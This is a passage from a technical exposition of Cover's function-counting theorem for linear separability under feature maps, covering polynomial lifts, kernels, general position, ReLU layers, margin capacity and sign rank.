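A feature map φ turns each object x into a list of d measurements. A dichotomy is φ-separable if some weight vector w makes w·φ(x) positive for every object in one class and negative for every object in the other. The boundary is a hyperplane in the feature space, but the corresponding set in the original space, where w·φ(x) = 0, can be curved.

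Every circle in the plane, for example, has an equation of the form

a(x² + y²) + bx + cy + e = 0.

This is quadratic in the coordinates but linear in the four numbers a, b, c and e. The features (x² + y², x, y, 1) therefore turn circles, and straight lines (a = 0), into hyperplanes in four dimensions. If no four of the N points lie on a common circle or line, the theorem applies with d = 4, and circles and lines can produce C(N,4) labelings, which for eight points is 128 of the 256 possible.

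Cover requires the family of surfaces to be linear in its parameters. Without this condition, the number of parameters can badly understate how many labelings the family can produce. For example, a classifier that takes the sign of sin(ax) has only one parameter, a, but can produce every labeling of arbitrarily many suitably placed points on a line.

The objects can also be things other than points in space, such as documents described by word counts. Cover credits Koford with the remark that the standard training procedure for a threshold unit still works on lifted inputs, reaching a separating surface in finitely many steps if one exists.

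### Polynomials on a line

The simplest lift starts from a single number. *A Primer on Quantum Machine Learning* (2025) gives an example with two classes on a line, one in a middle interval and the other on both sides of it. No single threshold separates them. The map x → (x, x²) puts the points on a parabola, where a straight line can separate the middle class at the bottom from the other class on the two arms.

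Higher powers allow more cuts, and here Cover's formula has a direct explanation. Take N distinct points on a line and the features 1, x, x², …, x^r, so that d = r + 1. The label of the leftmost point, together with the list of gaps where the label changes, determines the whole labeling. A polynomial of degree r has at most r zeros, so it can change sign in at most r of the N − 1 gaps. Any choice of r or fewer gaps is possible, because a polynomial with one zero in each chosen gap changes sign there and nowhere else among the points. The number of separable labelings is therefore

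2 · [ binom(N−1, 0) + binom(N−1, 1) + … + binom(N−1, r) ],

which is C(N,d). General position holds automatically, since no nonzero polynomial of degree r can vanish at r + 1 distinct points.

If the labels are random, each of the N − 1 gaps contains a change of label with probability one half, independently of the others. These gaps correspond to the N − 1 coin tosses of the previous section, and the labeling is separable when there are at most d − 1 changes.

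### Two lifts in numbers

Adding the product xy makes XOR separable, as the first section mentioned. *Linear Separability*, a university course chapter, gives explicit weights: 1 for x, 1 for y, −2 for xy and −0.5 for the constant. The weighted sum x + y − 2xy − 0.5 is 0.5 at (1,0) and (0,1), and −0.5 at (0,0) and (1,1), so it separates the classes. It also factors as

−2(x − ½)(y − ½),

so the boundary in the original plane consists of the two lines x = ½ and y = ½. The sum is positive wherever exactly one of the coordinates exceeds ½.

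The lift works because it breaks the linear relation that made XOR inseparable. The four corners, with a 1 appended, satisfied a relation with coefficients +1 for (0,0) and (1,1) and −1 for the other two. A new feature f breaks it if

f(0,0) + f(1,1) ≠ f(1,0) + f(0,1).

For f = xy, the two sides are 1 and 0, so the lifted corners are four linearly independent vectors in four dimensions, and all 16 labelings are separable. Almost any function would work, even one that assigns random numbers to the corners.

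The feature x² + y² is one of the exceptions, because both sides equal 2. But it does separate a disc from a ring around it. *Linear Separability* generates 50 random points within 0.8 of the origin and 80 points at distances between 1.5 and 2.5. The largest value of x² + y² among the inner points is 0.623 and the smallest among the outer points is 2.265, so a threshold of 1 separates the classes.

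This lift does not need more dimensions. The feature x² + y² and a constant give d = 2, whereas a line in the plane has three weights. With 130 points and d = 2, a hyperplane can produce only 260 of the 2^130 labelings, so the probability that a random labeling is separable is about 2 in 10^37. The ring is separable because whoever chose the feature knew to look for a ring.

The feature xy, which solves XOR, does not help with the ring either. Any function ax + by + cxy + e equals e at the origin. Its average over the four points (2,0), (−2,0), (0,2) and (0,−2) is also e, so it cannot be positive at the origin and negative at all four. Adding either xy or x² + y² to the coordinates and the constant gives d = 4, but each lift solves only one of the two problems.

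### Counting polynomial features

When the right feature is unknown, a common approach is to include every product of coordinates up to degree r. With n coordinates there are binom(n+r, r) such products, counting the constant, because each product, padded with 1s until it has exactly r factors, corresponds to a choice of r factors, with repetition, from the n coordinates and the number 1.

For quadratics in the plane, the formula gives six features: 1, x, y, x², xy and y². Their capacity is 12 points, provided no six of the points lie on a common conic. The abstract of Cover's 1965 paper gives the capacity as twice the number of degrees of freedom, which here must be counted as six, one for each weight. Geometers count five for a conic, because multiplying its equation by a constant does not change the curve.

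For 20 points in general position, the share of separable labelings rises quickly with the degree:

| Boundary in the plane | Features, d | Separable labelings of 20 points | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines | 3 | 382 | 0.04% |
| Quadratics | 6 | 33,328 | 3.2% |
| Cubics | 10 | 524,288 | 50% |
| Quartics | 15 | 1,038,504 | 99% |
| Quintics | 21 | 1,048,576 | 100% |

In higher dimensions, even a low-degree lift has many features. An image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 coordinates, and the quadratic lift has binom(786, 2) = 308,505 features. Its capacity is about 617,000 images if general position holds. General position fails if some pixels are blank in every image.

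Guyon, Boser and Vapnik, in *Automatic Capacity Tuning of Very Large VC-dimension Classifiers*, tried polynomial lifts on 16-by-16-pixel images of handwritten digits from real mail, using 7,300 for training and 2,000 for testing. The test error was 10.5% with a linear boundary and 5.8% with a quadratic one. It was lowest at degree four, at 4.9%, and rose to 5.2% at degree five. They estimated about a trillion parameters at degree five, using the rough formula n^r. Counting each distinct product once gives 9.7 billion.

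The lifts clearly helped, but the counting theorem explains only part of the improvement. The quadratic lift already has 33,153 distinct features, more than four per training image. If the lifted images are linearly independent, a hyperplane can realize every labeling of them at degree two and every higher degree, so the theorem cannot explain why degree four did best.

### Dimensions that add nothing

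A linear lift multiplies each point p by a matrix A, and w·(Ap) = (Aᵀw)·p. Every linear classifier on the lifted points is therefore a linear classifier on the original ones, with weights Aᵀw. Adding x + y, x − 3y or any other linear combination as a new coordinate for the corners of the square would leave XOR inseparable.

The number of separable dichotomies depends on the rank of the lifted points, which is the number of dimensions they span. A linear lift cannot raise this rank. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* proves that if the rank is r and every set of r lifted points is linearly independent, exactly C(N,r) dichotomies are separable, however many features there are.

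Nonlinear features can be redundant too for some inputs. If every coordinate is 0 or 1, then x² = x and the squares add nothing. On the eight corners of a cube, the quadratic lift has ten features but only seven independent ones: the constant, the three coordinates and the three products of pairs. The lifted corners are in general position in those seven dimensions, so 254 of the 256 labelings are separable, compared with 104 using planes in the original space. The two exceptions are parity, which is positive when the number of 1s is odd, and the same labeling with the signs reversed. Adding the product of all three coordinates makes these separable as well.

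### A lift that separates everything

A lift makes every labeling of N points separable if their images have rank N, the highest rank possible for N points. The easiest way to reach this rank is to send the first point to (1, 0, …, 0), the second to (0, 1, 0, …, 0), and so on. The images are the corners of a simplex, the generalization of a triangle or tetrahedron to any number of dimensions. If the labels are +1 and −1, the list of labels is a separating weight vector, because its inner product with the i-th image is the i-th label.

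For any N distinct training points, one can define a lift whose i-th feature is 1 if x equals the i-th training point and 0 otherwise. This lift makes all 2^N labelings of the points linearly separable. But it is only a lookup table, so every new point lifts to the zero vector and gets a score of zero, whatever the weights are.

A single labeling can be separated in just one dimension if the label itself is a feature. The geometry of hyperplanes allows this, but the theorem excludes it by fixing φ before any labels are assigned.

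### Kernels

Computing the features explicitly soon becomes impractical. Polynomials of degree five in 200 coordinates have 2.9 billion of them. Cortes and Vapnik (1995), in *Support-Vector Networks*, describe a way around this that relies on inner products. A kernel is a function K(x,z) that equals φ(x)·φ(z) but does not require computing φ. For two points in the plane,

(x·z + 1)² = 1 + 2x₁z₁ + 2x₂z₂ + x₁²z₁² + x₂²z₂² + 2x₁x₂z₁z₂.

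This is the inner product of φ(x) and φ(z) for

φ(x) = (1, √2x₁, √2x₂, x₁², x₂², √2x₁x₂).

These are the six quadratic features, some of them rescaled, which doesn't affect separability. For 784-pixel images, evaluating the same kernel takes 784 multiplications, an addition and a squaring, and avoids computing 308,505 features for each image.

The classifier does not need an explicit weight vector either. Any part of w that is perpendicular to all the lifted training points contributes nothing to their scores, so it can be dropped. The rest is a weighted sum of the lifted training points, w = α₁φ(x₁) + … + α_Nφ(x_N), and the score of any point x is

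α₁K(x₁,x) + … + α_NK(x_N,x).

The problem now has N coefficients to find instead of d weights, and d can be infinite. The inputs can be any kind of object, as with Cover's measurements. *A Survey on Graph Kernels* (2019) reviews kernels that compare whole graphs.

Separability now depends on the N × N matrix of values K(xᵢ,xⱼ). Multiplying this matrix by the list of coefficients gives the scores of the training points. If the matrix is invertible, then for any labeling, some list of coefficients gives every training point a score equal to its label, +1 or −1. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) calls a kernel positive definite if its matrix is positive definite, and hence invertible, for every set of distinct points. This holds exactly when the images of any distinct points are linearly independent.

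No polynomial kernel of fixed degree has this property on a continuous input space, because N eventually exceeds the number of features. The Gaussian kernel,

K(x,z) = exp(−|x − z|² / 2σ²),

does have it, for every width σ > 0. Suppose the images of some distinct points were dependent, so that c₁φ(x₁) + … + c_Nφ(x_N) = 0 with none of the coefficients zero. Taking the inner product with φ(x) gives c₁K(x₁,x) + … + c_NK(x_N,x) = 0 for every x. Multiplying by exp(|x|²/2σ²) turns each term into a nonzero constant times exp(x·xᵢ/σ²). Now let x move off to infinity in a direction in which the points xᵢ all have different projections. The term with the largest projection outgrows all the others combined, so the sum cannot stay at zero, and the images must be independent.

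*A Kernelization-Based Approach to Nonparametric Binary Choice Models* (2024) proves the same for every kernel whose functions can approximate all continuous functions, and shows that when inputs repeat, the rank of the matrix equals the number of distinct inputs. A Gaussian kernel can therefore separate any labeling of any finite data set, unless two identical inputs have different labels. The probability in Cover's theorem is then one for every N, so there is no threshold.

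How useful such a separation is depends on the kernel's width σ. Since K(x,x) = 1, all images lie on a unit sphere, as *On Inductive Biases for Machine Learning in Data Constrained Settings* (2023) points out, and the squared distance between two of them is 2 − 2K(x,z). If σ is a tenth of the distance between two points, K is about 2 · 10⁻²². The images are then almost exactly perpendicular, and the Gaussian lift is practically the simplex map. Setting each coefficient to the label of its training point separates the training set, but the score of a new point simply takes the sign of its nearest training point's label, because that point's term is much larger than the others. A wide kernel puts the images close together, which leaves a small margin. For XOR on the unit square, the best hyperplane through the origin has a margin of about 0.2 when σ = 1 and only 0.0025 when σ = 10.

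The Gaussian kernel can still be a good choice. Steinwart proved in *On the Influence of the Kernel* that classifiers using it approach the lowest possible error on a large class of problems as the data grow, if the penalty that keeps the boundary simple is well chosen. But this guarantee depends on how training chooses among the separating hyperplanes, and the counting theorem is only about whether one exists.

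### The slogan against the theorem

Adding features to an existing list never makes a separable dichotomy inseparable, since the new weights can be zero. If the lifted points are in general position both before and after, one more feature makes exactly 2 · binom(N−1, d) further dichotomies separable. Replacing features, however, can make a separable dichotomy inseparable. For example, the single feature x² + y² separates the disc from the ring, but it cannot separate (1,0) from (−1,0), although any vertical line between them can.

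The theorem does not identify which dichotomies become separable, so it cannot be used to choose φ. Separability alone is not enough to choose φ either, once a lift separates every dichotomy. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) compared a Gaussian kernel on the raw coordinates with features taken from a trained neural network. Both recovered a circular boundary well, but the Gaussian kernel followed an elliptical boundary less closely than the network features did.

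How much extra dimensions help also depends on the starting point. According to *Linear Separability*, doubling the number of dimensions raises the fraction of dichotomies that are separable from almost none to almost all. That is true for large d when there are three points per weight, because doubling reduces the ratio to 1.5. With ten points per weight, doubling reduces it to five, and almost no dichotomies are separable before or after.

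Teachers have also used the same curve to argue against high dimensions. *Curse of dimensionality*, a 37steps post on pattern recognition, is by a teacher who taught for 25 years that there is no reason to expect a classifier that can separate any labels to predict well, so features should number at most half the training objects. The teacher dropped the argument after neural networks and support vector machines kept succeeding with more features than the rule allowed. The mathematics was right, but it treats all labelings as equally likely, and people choose problems and measurements for which similar objects tend to belong to the same class. The same objection applies to the slogan, whose opposite advice is based on the same probabilities.

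Levin (2026) defends an extreme version of this view in *Understanding the Nature of Generative AI as Threshold Logic in High-Dimensional Space*, arguing that in high dimensions a single hyperplane "can separate almost any configuration of points" and that this abundance of separating hyperplanes makes generative AI possible. The main example is XOR, which becomes linearly separable when the product of its inputs is added as a third coordinate. Researchers responded to the perceptron's failure on XOR by adding layers, but on Levin's account they could have added coordinates instead.

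Levin sets the limit too high, at 2,000 points in 1,000 dimensions, where only half of all labelings are separable; 1,800 points would have been a safe figure. The added coordinates must also be independent of the old ones on the points being separated, as the product is for XOR and a sum would not be. Most logical functions of many variables are not linearly separable, and Levin offers higher dimension as the remedy. But adding inputs makes the problem harder, because a function of n binary inputs labels 2^n points. Making even half of all functions of 20 inputs separable would require at least 524,288 features.

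Levin is also wrong to write that nobody proposed solving XOR with more coordinates instead of more layers. Cover's 1964 report describes lifting by products of coordinates and credits Koford with observing how easy it is to build. Kernel methods later made the same idea standard practice.

Levin does not claim, however, that high dimension alone makes classes separable. Cover's theorem applies to points in general position, Levin writes, whereas real images and texts lie on curved surfaces of much lower dimension, and their classes can be too entangled for any hyperplane to separate. Levin holds that the network's layers do the untangling. On this view, high dimension provides room for a separation, but whether one exists depends on the features the layers compute.

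## When the points are not in general position

General position fails when d of the points lie on a common φ-surface, the set of inputs x with w·φ(x) = 0 for some nonzero weight vector w. Fewer dichotomies are then separable, and the loss can be negligible or nearly total, depending on how the points are arranged.

### Which random data satisfy the condition

If the distribution of the inputs gives every φ-surface probability zero, the points are in general position with probability one. Suppose the points arrive one at a time. A new point breaks general position only if its lift is a weighted sum of d − 1 or fewer earlier lifts. Those earlier lifts lie in a hyperplane through the origin, so the new point would have to lie on the corresponding φ-surface. There are finitely many such groups of earlier lifts, and each surface has probability zero, so with probability one the new point lies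 on none of these surfaces.

Häberle and Bölcskei prove a version of this result for volume instead of probability, and show that the condition is also necessary. If some surface has probability p > 0, then d independently drawn points all land on it with probability p^d. Their lifts then lie in a (d − 1)-dimensional subspace, so they are linearly dependent. In a large sample of N points, about pN land on the surface, so general position almost certainly fails.

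Gaussian points are in general position, and so are points spread uniformly over a sphere. Pastore and colleagues mistakenly also list points whose n coordinates are independent random choices of +1 or −1. Every such point has either x₁ = x₂ or x₁ = −x₂, so it lies on one of two hyperplanes through the origin. Among 2n − 1 points, at least n must lie on the same hyperplane, and those n are linearly dependent. Therefore 2n such points, the number at the theorem's threshold, cannot be in general position.

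Random points with ±1 coordinates may not be in general position, but a 1986 theorem of Zoltán Füredi on random corners of a cube implies that they have the same threshold. When the dimension n is large, the probability of separating randomly labeled points of this kind drops from near one to near zero around 2n points.

### Duplicates and redundant features

A classifier gives identical inputs the same label. If one of N points is a copy of another and the remaining N−1 are in general position, the number of separable dichotomies is therefore C(N−1,d). For 20 points and d = 10, one duplicate lowers the count from 524,288 to 310,764, or from 50% of all labelings to about 30%.

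This overstates the practical harm, because half of all labelings give the two copies different labels, which a sensible data set would not do. Among the labelings that give the copies the same label, 59% are separable, which is more than when no point is duplicated.

Redundant features lower the effective d. Suppose a table has one column each for red, green and blue, with a 1 in the column of an item's color and 0 in the other two. The three columns always add up to 1, which is the constant feature, so the three columns and the constant together span only three dimensions.

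If k of the n coordinates are fixed at zero for all inputs, the theorem holds with n − k in place of n. If they are fixed at values that are not all zero, they together act as a threshold, and the theorem holds with n − k + 1. For example, points in the plane with a 1 appended have n = 3 and k = 1, so their count uses 3 − 1 + 1 = 3. Pastore and colleagues give n − k for both cases.

### Four vectors with one dependence

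Take three linearly independent vectors x₁, x₂ and x₃ in three dimensions, and let x₄ = x₁ + x₂. Then w·x₄ = w·x₁ + w·x₂ for any weights w. The vectors x₁, x₂ and x₃ can have any labels. If x₁ and x₂ have the same label, x₄ must have it too, and if they have different labels, x₄ can have either. The labels of x₁ and x₂ are the same in two cases and different in two, so there are 2 · 1 + 2 · 2 = 6 labelings of x₁, x₂ and x₄. Since x₃ can have either label in each case, the total is 12, compared with 14 in general position.

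Cover's proof fails at the projection step. Projecting along x₄ sends x₁ and x₂ to opposite vectors, because their sum projects to zero. The three projected points then have four separable dichotomies instead of six, and adding x₄ brings the total to 8 + 4 = 12.

In the plane, the same thing happens when a point D is the midpoint of A and B, and a fourth point C is off their line. No line can separate D from both A and B, which rules out four labelings, two for each label of C. Moving D off the line by a small distance ε restores general position, and two of the four labelings become separable. But any line that produces one of them must pass between D and the segment from A to B, so its margin is at most ε/2. Measurement noise can therefore restore Cover's count without making the extra labelings useful.

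### Bounds from two kinds of rank

A companion paper by the same two researchers, *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, starts from an exact formula that holds for any arrangement of nonzero lifted points. The formula uses the difference between the number of points in each subset and the number of dimensions they span. The number of separable dichotomies is the number of subsets for which this difference is even, minus the number for which it is odd. For the four vectors above, the difference is odd for {x₁, x₂, x₄}, which has three points in two dimensions, and for the full set, which has four points in three. It is even for the other 14 subsets, so there are 14 − 2 = 12 separable dichotomies.

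The formula is rarely practical because N points have 2^N subsets. The paper therefore bounds the count using the rank r of the lifted points and their Kruskal rank s. The Kruskal rank is the largest number s such that every set of s lifted points is linearly independent. If s = r, the count is C(N,r). If s is positive but smaller than r, the count lies strictly between C(N,s) and C(N,r). If s = 0, some lifted point is the zero vector, and no dichotomy is separable.

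The four vectors have s = 2 and r = 3, so the bounds are 8 and 14. The eight corners of a cube, with a 1 appended to each, have s = 3 and r = 4, so the bounds are 58 and 128. The true number is 104.

The lower bound can be very weak, because a single small dependent group determines s. In the example with 20 points and one duplicate, s is 1 and the lower bound is 2, while the true count is 310,764. Finding s is also computationally hard in general. Researchers in compressed sensing, who reconstruct signals from few measurements, call s + 1 the "spark" and face the same difficulty in computing it.

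### Flat and curved data

The same paper derives exact counts for data that fill only a small part of the input space, such as sparse signals. A signal is k-sparse if it is a weighted sum of at most k elements of a fixed basis. Natural images, for example, are approximately sparse in a wavelet basis. The k-sparse signals form a union of k-dimensional subspaces, one for each choice of k basis elements.

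If the points within each subspace are in general position there and none lies in two subspaces, the count depends only on how many points each subspace contains. Consider six points in three dimensions:

- If all six lie in one plane through the origin, 12 dichotomies are separable.
- If three lie in each of two such planes, 28 are.
- In general position, 32 are.

In the extreme case, all the points lie on the two coordinate axes of a plane. A line through the origin can label them in only four ways, however many there are, because the signs of its two weights determine every label.

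The separation capacity for k-sparse signals is 2k, regardless of their length. A linear classifier on 3-sparse signals of length 100 has a capacity of 6 instead of 200. As with the feature maps discussed earlier, this capacity is guaranteed for almost every sample, including those in which all points share one subspace. The signals in this example can lie in any of 161,700 subspaces, so a typical sample is spread over many of them, and far more of its labelings are separable than a capacity of 6 would imply.

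A curved piece of data can span more dimensions than it has itself. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* divides the data into pieces, chosen so that any part of a piece with positive size spans as many dimensions as the whole piece. As with feature maps, the capacity is twice the smallest of these spanning dimensions. The curve (1, x, x², …, x^(d−1)) is one-dimensional, but even a short arc of it spans all d dimensions, so its capacity is 2d. A straight segment that does not point at the origin spans two dimensions, so its capacity is 4. Joining such a segment to the curve lowers the capacity of the whole to 4.

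Points on a low-dimensional surface can therefore still be in general position. If images lie on a curved surface of this kind, Cover's count may still apply to them in full, and it fails only to the extent that parts of the surface are flat.

### Filters, polynomials and pooling

A feature map can also send data into a subspace. Häberle and Bölcskei analyze this in scattering networks, which resemble convolutional neural networks but have fixed filters instead of learned ones. Each layer passes a signal through several filters and applies a nonlinear function to every sample of the results. It may then pool the results by thinning out or averaging the samples. A linear classifier uses the outputs of all layers as features.

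A filter keeps only some of the signal's frequencies, so its output spans only as many dimensions as there are frequencies left. The nonlinear function can create new frequencies. For a signal of 25 complex samples and a filter that keeps five neighboring frequencies, squaring the absolute value of each sample raises the number of dimensions from five to nine, while the absolute value without the square raises it to 25. Polynomials of low degree create only a limited number of new frequencies. Häberle and Bölcskei prove that if the filter keeps at least two frequencies, a broad class of other functions, including the absolute value, reaches the most dimensions possible for any function that acts on each sample separately.

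That maximum can still be less than the length of the signal. If a signal has 24 samples and the filter keeps only even-numbered frequencies, the output repeats after 12 samples. Any function that acts on each sample separately preserves the repetition, so the output never spans more than 12 dimensions.

Pooling also reduces the number of dimensions. Keeping every second sample of 24 leaves at most 12 dimensions, and averaging removes one dimension for each frequency it cancels. But pooling makes the features less sensitive to shifts of the input, which is usually why designers include it.

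Their design rule is to make the outputs span as much of the feature space as possible within the first few layers, since little of the signal's energy reaches the deeper ones. This calls for combining non-polynomial functions with filters whose frequencies do not fit a repeating pattern like the one above.

They computed the capacity of three-layer networks for signals of 25 samples, with two sets of filters and four nonlinear functions:

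| Filters | Squared absolute value | Absolute value | tanh | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weyl–Heisenberg (shifted copies of one frequency band) | 84 | 301 | 1,723 | 565 |
| Wavelet (stretched copies of one filter) | 805 | 860 | 3,188 | 2,869 |

The squared absolute value is the only polynomial, and it comes last in both rows, as the rule predicts. With wavelets, however, omitting the square adds only 7%, while changing the filters makes a much larger difference, from 84 to 805.

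The three highest figures cannot be right for the networks as described. Each network has 85 signals: the input, then 4, 16 and 64 in successive layers. A final filter keeps five frequencies of each signal, leaving at most five complex dimensions, or ten real ones. The total is therefore at most 850 dimensions, and the capacity at most 1,700. The paper's general upper bound gives the same limit. The figures are averages over ten runs, in which the paper reports minor numerical instabilities, and rounding errors may have added spurious dimensions.

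The figure of 301 results from redundant filters in the later layers. After the first layer all signals are real, and two filters that keep mirror-image frequencies of a real signal give outputs with the same absolute value, so half of the later filters add nothing new. Without the duplicate outputs, the network has 28 outputs besides the filtered input, which gives a capacity of exactly 300.

The experiment measured capacity, not classification error, so it does not test whether following the rule improves predictions. Following it may not help, because pooling lowers capacity by discarding differences that are often irrelevant to the label.

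### ReLU units that switch off

Most neural networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose we lift a single number x to the three features 1, max(0, x) and max(0, x − 1). Every negative input lifts to (1, 0, 0), so no hyperplane can separate two negative inputs. Three features would have a capacity of 6 if the lifted points were in general position, but the capacity for negative inputs is 2, because their lifts span only one dimension.

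Replacing the ReLU with the smooth function log(1 + e^x) restores the capacity to 6. The three features are then analytic, meaning they have convergent power series around every point. As with polynomials, a weighted sum of them is zero throughout an interval only if it is zero everywhere. But the improvement is mostly theoretical, because log(1 + e^x) differs by only about two billionths between x = −20 and x = −30, so a hyperplane separating those two lifted points has almost no margin.

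Adding more ReLUs does not solve the problem. A layer of d ReLUs without thresholds divides its n-dimensional input space into regions, and within each region the same units are active. Each active unit computes a linear function of the input, so the lifts from one region span at most n dimensions, however large d is. The capacity for points in that region is therefore at most 2n, the same as for a linear classifier on the raw inputs. Pastore and colleagues list layers of random ReLUs among the feature maps that preserve general position, but for Gaussian inputs there is a positive probability that such a layer does not preserve it.

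The capacity is zero if every unit is off throughout some region of the input space, since all points there lift to the zero vector. Such a region exists exactly when the units' weight vectors lie in a common hemisphere. If the weights are random and symmetric about the origin, Wendel's theorem gives the probability of this as C(d,n)/2^d, which is one half when there are twice as many units as input dimensions.

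These failures seldom matter for a scattered sample. A layer of 1,000 random units on 100 inputs has about 10^139 regions, and among a few thousand Gaussian inputs, practically no two share a region. Failures are more likely among similar inputs, because they tend to switch on the same units. A unit that is off for every training input is a feature that is always zero, so it should not count toward d.

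### Corners of the cube

Threshold functions are the Boolean functions that a linear classifier can compute, or equivalently the separable dichotomies of the corners of a cube. With a free threshold, general position allows at most n points on a hyperplane, but each face of an n-dimensional cube contains 2^(n−1) corners. Cover's upper bound on the number of threshold functions is C(2^n, n+1).

| Inputs, n | All Boolean functions | Cover's bound | Threshold functions | Share of all functions |
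|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 14 | 14 | 88% |
| 3 | 256 | 128 | 104 | 41% |
| 4 | 65,536 | 3,882 | 1,882 | 2.9% |
| 5 | 4,294,967,296 | 412,736 | 94,572 | 0.002% |
| 6 | 1.8 · 10^19 | 151,223,522 | 15,028,134 | 8 in 10^13 |

For six inputs, the true number is a tenth of Cover's bound. The lower bound from the Kruskal rank s is much further off, at only 4,034. It is this low because the four corners of any square face are dependent, so s is 3 for every cube of three or more dimensions.

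Cover's bound is accurate on a logarithmic scale. For n ≥ 2 inputs it is below 2^(n²), and Yuri Zuev proved in 1989 that the exponent n² is correct to leading order. There are 2^(2^n) Boolean functions in total. Threshold functions are therefore rare mainly because n + 1 weights are few compared with 2^n points, and the special position of the corners matters much less. With 20 inputs, fewer than 2^400 of the 2^1,048,576 Boolean functions are threshold functions.

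## The cost in margin and dimension

Cover's count includes a labeling if any hyperplane separates it, even one that almost touches the nearest point. The distance from the hyperplane to that point is the margin.

When a separation has almost no margin, slight noise in the points or rounding the weights to a computer's precision can put a point on the wrong side of the hyperplane. A thin margin can also make learning slow. Albert Novikoff proved in 1962 that the perceptron, the standard training procedure for a threshold unit, makes at most (R/m)² corrections on any sequence of examples, where R is the length of the longest point and m is a margin that some hyperplane through the origin achieves. With R = 1, the bound is 100 corrections for a margin of 0.1 and a million for 0.001. The bound does not depend on the number of dimensions, which is one reason theorists use margins to explain good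 predictions.

### Capacity with a required margin

In 1987 the physicist Elizabeth Gardner worked out how many random points a linear classifier can separate if every point must be at least a distance κ from the hyperplane. Suppose each of the d coordinates has mean 0 and variance 1. The points have length about √d, but their distances from a hyperplane through the origin chosen independently of them are typically about 1, however large d is. Gardner measured κ on the scale of these distances, so a margin of κ = 1 is about 1/√d of a point's length.

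For large d and random labels, the capacity in points per weight is

α(κ) = 1 / [ (1 + κ²)Φ(κ) + κϕ(κ) ],

where Φ is the normal distribution function, as before, and ϕ is the normal density. At κ = 0 the bracket is one half, which gives Cover's 2 points per weight. At κ = 1 it is 2 · 0.841 + 0.242 = 1.925, which gives 0.52.

| Required margin κ | Points per weight | Random points for d = 1,000 | Margin as a share of the points' length, d = 1,000 |
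|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2,000 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1.71 | 1,710 | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 961 | 1.6% |
| 1 | 0.52 | 520 | 3.2% |
| 2 | 0.20 | 200 | 6.3% |

A classifier with 1,000 weights therefore loses about three quarters of its capacity if it must leave a margin of 3% of the points' length. The formula also gives the largest possible margin for a given number of points. In 1,000 dimensions, 1,800 random points are almost certainly separable, but κ can be at most about 0.067, which is a margin of 0.2% of their length.

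*On the capacity of neural networks* (2022) gives the bracket as an integral. For a hyperplane chosen without looking at the labels, the signed distance of a point (positive on the correct side) is a standard normal variable, and the integral is the average squared amount by which this distance falls short of κ. When d is large, separation with margin κ is possible if N times this average is less than d.

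Gardner derived the formula with a non-rigorous method from statistical physics. According to *A note on the capacity of the binary perceptron* (2024), Shcherbina and Tirozzi proved it in 2002, and *Negative spherical perceptron* (2013) reports another proof for all κ ≥ 0. Unlike Cover's count, the formula depends on where the points are. Moving two oppositely labeled points closer together can make the margin arbitrarily small without changing the number of separable labelings.

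A margin also protects against errors in the input. A pattern of many inputs, each +1 or −1, that lies exactly at κ = 1 keeps its label about 98% of the time when a random 5% of its inputs flip. With the same fraction flipped, a pattern that almost touches the hyperplane loses its label about half the time.

Coarse weights also lower the capacity. If every weight must be +1 or −1, the predicted capacity is about 0.833 points per weight, and *A note on the capacity of the binary perceptron* proves that it is at most 0.847. A classifier that uses a randomly chosen fraction ρ of its n inputs can separate 2ρn random points. *Storage capacity of perceptron with variable selection* (Xu, Ohzeki and Kabashima, 2025) finds that it can separate more if it picks the best inputs after seeing the labels.

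### Many labelings of the same points

A feature map usually has to serve more than one classification task. For example, a user may need to sort the same photographs by subject, place and time of day, using one set of points and a separate hyperplane for each labeling. The table below lists four labelings of the corners of a square. In each labeling, a corner gets a plus if an even number of the coordinates listed for that labeling are 1.

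| Coordinates | (0,0) | (0,1) | (1,0) | (1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | + | + | + | + |
| x | + | + | − | − |
| y | + | − | + | − |
| x and y | + | − | − | + |

The sign rank of a table is the smallest dimension d in which the points can be placed so that, for each row, some hyperplane through the origin produces that row's signs. Three of the points can go at the corners of a triangle and the fourth inside it, instead of all four at the corners of a square, where no line can produce the last row. As the proof section showed, lines can then split the four points into two pairs in every possible way, so d = 3 is enough.

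Two weights are too few to produce the matrix's four rows. Four points in two dimensions have at most eight separable labelings, so the four rows and their opposites would have to be all eight. But labelings in neighboring regions of weight space differ at only one point, while any two of the rows and their opposites differ at two or more. The sign rank is therefore 3.

Sign rank is at most N, because the simplex lift makes every labeling of N points separable. It is also at least the VC dimension of the table's rows, as Alon, Moran and Yehudayoff (2016) note in *Sign rank versus VC dimension*. Sign rank can be much smaller than N. For example, suppose each row has a plus for one point and a minus for all the others. One can place the points on a circle and separate each from the rest with a line. The sign rank of this table is 3 for every N ≥ 4.

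Computing the sign rank exactly is NP-hard, but it can be bounded from above. If the points can be ordered so that no row changes sign more than s times, polynomials of degree at most s can produce every row, so the sign rank is at most s + 1. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-based Link Prediction* (Badreddine, van Krieken and Serafini, 2026) applies this bound to knowledge graphs, which are databases of facts such as which drugs treat which diseases. If no query has more than c correct answers, vectors of 2c + 1 dimensions can give every correct answer a positive score and every other entry a negative one. To represent every possible graph, however, the vectors would need at least one dimension per entry.

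### Simple classes that need many dimensions

Ben-David, Eiron and Simon proved in 2002 that classes of low VC dimension, which can be learned from few examples, usually cannot be represented in few dimensions. For a fixed VC dimension, the number of dimensions needed (the sign rank) grows as a power of N for most classes on N points. They concluded that no method that lifts data and then separates it linearly can preserve good learning guarantees for every class. Their explicit bound becomes informative at VC dimension 4, where it is about N^(1/4). Alon and colleagues raised this to N^(2/3), up to a logarithmic factor, and showed that a VC dimension of 2 can already require about √N.

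The argument for VC dimension 2 compares two counts. N points and N hyperplanes in d dimensions have 2Nd coordinates, so they can produce at most 2^(Nd log N) different tables of signs, up to a constant factor in the exponent. The second count uses a finite projective plane, a system of N points and N lines in which each line contains about √N points and any two lines share exactly one. A table with a row for each line and a plus for each point on it has about N^(3/2) pluses. Changing any subset of them to minuses keeps the VC dimension at most 2, because realizing every labeling of three points would require two lines that share two points. This gives about 2^(N^(3/2)) tables, so by the first count most of them must have sign rank at least about √N / log N.

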